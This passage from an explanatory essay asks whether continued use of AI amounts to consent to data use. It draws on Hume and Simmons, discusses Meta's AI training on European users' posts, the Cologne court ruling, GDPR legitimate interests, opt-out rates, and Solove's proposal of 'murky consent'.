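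David Hume replied to such arguments in *Of the Original Contract* (1748). He wrote that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives on his daily wages has no free choice to leave his country. Hume thought we might as well say that a man consents to a captain's authority by staying on a ship, even though somebody carried him aboard asleep and he would drown if he jumped off.

Many people first encountered AI in a search engine or office program they already used, much as Hume's passenger was carried aboard while asleep. Ruth, for example, found one morning that the accounting software she had bought now had an AI assistant. Hume's example fits less well when it comes to leaving, since his passenger would drown. Giving up a chatbot may be only slightly inconvenient for one person, while someone whose employer requires her to use it may lose her job. Even a passenger who boarded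 willingly would have agreed only to the voyage, and not to let the captain read his letters.

In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), the philosopher A. John Simmons tried to specify when silence counts as consent. In his example, the chairman of a company board announces a new time for a meeting and asks if anyone objects. Nobody speaks, so everyone has consented. Simmons identified five conditions for silence to count as consent in this way, and continued use of AI meets few of them.

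| For silence to count as consent | When people simply keep using AI |
|---|---|
| People know that the situation calls for their consent | Nobody has put a question to them |
| They have a reasonable time to object and know how to do it | No such period exists, and no agreed way of objecting |
| They know when that time ends | It never began |
| Objecting is reasonably easy | Easy for a chatbot, hard for AI that a bank or employer uses |
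| Objecting does not cost them dearly | Depends on their job, school and savings |

Almost no one's use of AI meets the first three conditions, even among people who love AI. Simmons distinguished consent from approval, which is an attitude people can hold without being asked. People who cite AI's popularity would do better to claim that the public approves of it, since polls can test that. But the polls don't show blanket approval. Even among Americans who use AI frequently, most oppose new data centres in their area.

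Fairness may require people who benefit from AI to give something in return, such as paying for a subscription, but that doesn't give a company permission to do whatever it likes with their data.

### Meta and Europeans' public posts

In June 2024, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, told European users that it was changing its privacy policy to train AI on their content. The privacy group noyb complained to regulators in 11 countries, and Meta held off after Ireland's data protection authority asked it to wait. In April 2025, Meta announced that it would go ahead. Fortune (2025) reported that the training data would include adults' public posts and comments and people's questions to Meta's AI assistant. Users could object through an online form. Training began on 27 May.

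Meta relied on "legitimate interests" rather than consent, which are two of the GDPR's six legal grounds for processing personal data. Legitimate interests covers processing that a company needs for a legitimate purpose, unless the interests or rights of the people concerned outweigh it. News reports often overlook the grounds other than consent. Cole (2026), in *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object*, wrongly writes that the GDPR requires explicit consent to use personal data. American privacy law often treats a failure to opt out as consent, but the GDPR does not, so Meta could not have obtained Europeans' consent by waiting for them to object.

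A German consumer organisation, the Verbraucherzentrale of North Rhine-Westphalia, asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop Meta from training AI on its users' public content. The court refused on 23 May 2025. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the judges accepted that developing and selling an AI assistant was a legitimate interest. They found the data necessary because Meta had plausibly shown that alternatives such as synthetic data would not work as well. They then weighed Meta's interest against those of its users, and counted in Meta's favour that it used only public content, removed direct identifiers such as names and telephone numbers, and let people object before training started. They also thought users could have expected Meta to train on anything they posted after 26 June 2024, because it had told them about the training.

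The consumer organisation's second argument, unlike its first, depended on consent. The Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law, restricts large platforms from combining personal data from different services unless users agree, and Meta was pooling posts from Facebook and Instagram. The court decided that the restriction applied only when a company deliberately linked the same person's data. Pesch (2025) objects in *AI hot mess* that this reading is narrower than the law's wording.

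Freshfields (2025), another law firm, found the ruling convincing and in line with regulators' views, but Germany's federal data protection commissioner called it "unbelievable", according to heise online's *Cologne ruling*. One concern was sensitive information, such as a post about an illness. Pesch points out that the GDPR does not list legitimate interests among the grounds for processing such data.

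Resignation matters in this case because the court treated the objection form as a safeguard, and the form does not protect people who do not use it because they think it is useless. People who thought so were partly right. Pesch notes that Meta gave people no way to object to training on what others posted about them, which left people without accounts unprotected. Meta told those who had objected that it might still train on information about them in other users' public posts. The Hamburg Data Protection Commissioner's *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025) explains that an objection stops future training but cannot undo past training. The Norwegian Consumer Council, Forbrukerrådet (2025), complained that Meta's deadline of 27 May was unlawful because people may object at any time.

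In *Meta is about to start AI training on public EU user data*, Barczentewicz makes a reasonable case for Meta. He says the company arguably went further than the GDPR requires by accepting objections without conditions before training began. If that were not enough, he argues, nobody could train AI models in the EU. He adds that asking for consent would raise the same difficulty, because people can also withdraw consent after training. That is true, but under a consent rule Meta would have had to leave out the data of everyone who never answered.

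### What has happened since

The Cologne decision was final in the urgent proceedings (Loschelder, 2025). The Hamburg regulator, who had told the court of serious concerns, dropped a plan to act on its own against Meta. In August 2025, another German court rejected a Dutch foundation's attempt to stop the training because the foundation had waited too long for the matter to be urgent. Neither court held that users had consented.

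In October 2026, EU governments agreed on a new GDPR article on AI that would write the Cologne approach into law. Companies could develop and run AI on the basis of legitimate interests, without consent, though people could still object (Cornelißen, 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*). noyb's *AI* (2026) calls this "digital expropriation" and says that companies' interests would generally override people's rights, but Cornelißen reads the text as still requiring interests to be weighed case by case. The article is not yet law, and the European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*).

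The governments also rejected a proposal that would have required websites to follow a privacy choice that users set once in their browser. That rejection may matter as much as the article on AI to someone who is tired of refusing on every site.

Public complaints can win small concessions that no single shop owner could get by declining a company's terms. In October 2026, Meta published new terms for business accounts that would let it train AI on content from connected websites, which infuriated artists and small businesses. Cole reports that Meta postponed the change by three weeks, deleted the word "train" and limited the permitted uses to advertising and business products, though the terms still gave it wide latitude.

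### What a low objection rate can show

When only a few users object to something, a company has little reason to conclude that the rest don't mind. noyb commissioned a survey of 1,000 Meta users in Germany, in which 27% had never heard of Meta's plan to use their data for AI and only 7% wanted it to (noyb, 2025).

Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of these users had objected. Of every 100 users, 90 would have stayed silent. Of those, 27 didn't know about the plan, so we can't infer their opinion of it from their silence. At most seven of the remaining 63 wanted Meta to have their data, so at least 56 would have known about the plan, not wanted it, and done nothing.

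Those 56 are not necessarily resigned. Some may not have found the form, or may have meant to fill it in and forgotten. Others may not have cared, since people can have no wish for something to happen and still not mind if it does. The survey shows that few Germans would have volunteered their posts, but not that 93% were opposed. noyb also stretches its figures by applying a German result to the whole EU when it says that at least 68 million people never heard of the plan.

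How many people object depends heavily on how a company asks them. Solove cites a survey from the early days of an American law that let bank customers opt out of some data sharing. Only 0.5% had done so. When iPhone users were asked directly whether to allow tracking, a great many refused. This difference is unlikely to arise because people care so much less about their bank records.

A low opt-out rate is much less informative than a high one. If 40% of users find and submit a hidden opt-out form, at least that many are opposed, but if only 2% do, the other 98% could hold any view. A low rate would be more informative if the company had asked everyone a clear question, made "no" as easy as "yes", and honoured the answer.

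Meta could measure the difference by showing a random half of its users the usual notification and the other half a screen with two equal buttons. If far more people in the second group refused, much of the silence was due to the notification. To identify resigned users, Meta would also need to ask people whether they expected it to respect a refusal. Those who said they disliked the training but allowed it because they expected Meta to ignore them would be resigned in the full sense.

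### In defence of resigned agreement

Adults resign themselves to terms all the time, and courts would disrupt commerce if they cancelled every agreement that one side signed reluctantly. Ruth's assistant may save her five hours a week. She might prefer better terms, but she would rather have the software on these terms than go without it, and it seems condescending to tell her that her decision doesn't count. Cancelling the agreement might also hurt her, because the company would lose its obligation under the agreement to look after her files.

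Solove accepts part of this. Some people gladly trade their data for discounts or free services, and he thinks respecting their autonomy requires leaving them some freedom to do so, even when they choose badly or know too little.

The defence works best for the basic exchange of money for a service. Ruth can grudgingly accept the price because the company needs her money to provide the service, but it doesn't need to train a model on her client notes to add up her columns. The GDPR similarly requires regulators to consider whether a company has made its service conditional on consent to processing that the service doesn't require.

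A real benefit also doesn't prove that the terms were fair. In a 1903 English case, a ship was in danger of colliding with another in a harbour, and the master of a tug offered his help for "£1,000 or no rope". The ship's master agreed. He fully understood the terms and was far better off with the rope than without it, but the court set the agreement aside and awarded £200 instead.

### Solove's murky consent

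Solove wants privacy law to do something similar. He says the law now treats consent as either given or not given, and once it is given, a company can do a great deal. He proposes a middle category, "murky consent", for agreements too doubtful to deserve full force. Murky consent would give a company a weak, restricted licence to use the data, which a regulator could cancel, and the company would owe the person four duties.

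1. **To obtain consent appropriately.** Ruth's company could not hide the switch or wear her down with repeated requests.
2. **To avoid thwarting reasonable expectations.** She typed the notes to keep her clients' accounts, so using them to build a new product would need a strong justification.
3. **Loyalty.** The company could not use what it learned from her notes against her.
4. **To avoid unreasonable risk.** It could not train a model that might tell a stranger about one of her clients' tax debts.

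These duties suit resigned people because they protect people whether or not they read, hope or object. Solove thinks trying to make privacy consent meaningful is futile, so he wants the law to ensure that what people agree to is good for them. In an invited response, Elvy (2024) shares his concern about the limits of consent but looks for ways to make consent more meaningful.

Resignation could still weaken the second duty. If people come to expect that every company will train AI on everything they type, a company that does so won't violate their expectations. The Cologne court's reasoning shows how this could happen, because the court treated Meta's own announcement as a reason for users to expect the training. Regulators could prevent this by asking what people are entitled to expect rather than what they do expect.

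### What could replace consent

A government could impose a duty of loyalty on companies whether or not users click "I agree". Doctors and lawyers are fiduciaries, so they must put their patients' or clients' interests ahead of their own. The legal scholar Jack Balkin has proposed similar duties for companies that hold people's data. Lina Khan and David Pozen replied in 2019 that a company that depends on targeted advertising can't be loyal to both its users and its shareholders. Their objection is stronger against Meta than against Ruth's software company, which she pays directly.

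Bans are simpler. The EU's AI Act prohibits companies from building facial-recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping people's faces from the internet, and no company can avoid the prohibition by adding a line to its terms. The ban protects people who are resigned to scraping as much as those who are angry about it. But a ban also stops people from accepting a practice they would happily have agreed to, so it suits practices that hardly anyone has a good reason to accept.

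Collective bargaining still lets people refuse terms, but they refuse as a group, with more leverage than any one member has. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for 148 days in 2023. Their new contract barred studios from requiring them to use AI and obliged studios to tell them when material they were given was AI-generated. A single writer who refused a studio's terms would probably have lost the job. The contract did not settle whether studios could train AI on the writers' scripts, so even a strong union got only part of what its members wanted.

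Ruth's professional association could try the same thing by telling the software company that its members would all leave unless it stopped training on client notes by default. She could join without believing that her own refusal mattered. But most people whose data trains AI belong to no such group, and Ruth's clients would have no part in the negotiation. They would have to rely on her association to consider their interests, or on a law that protected them without their having to ask.
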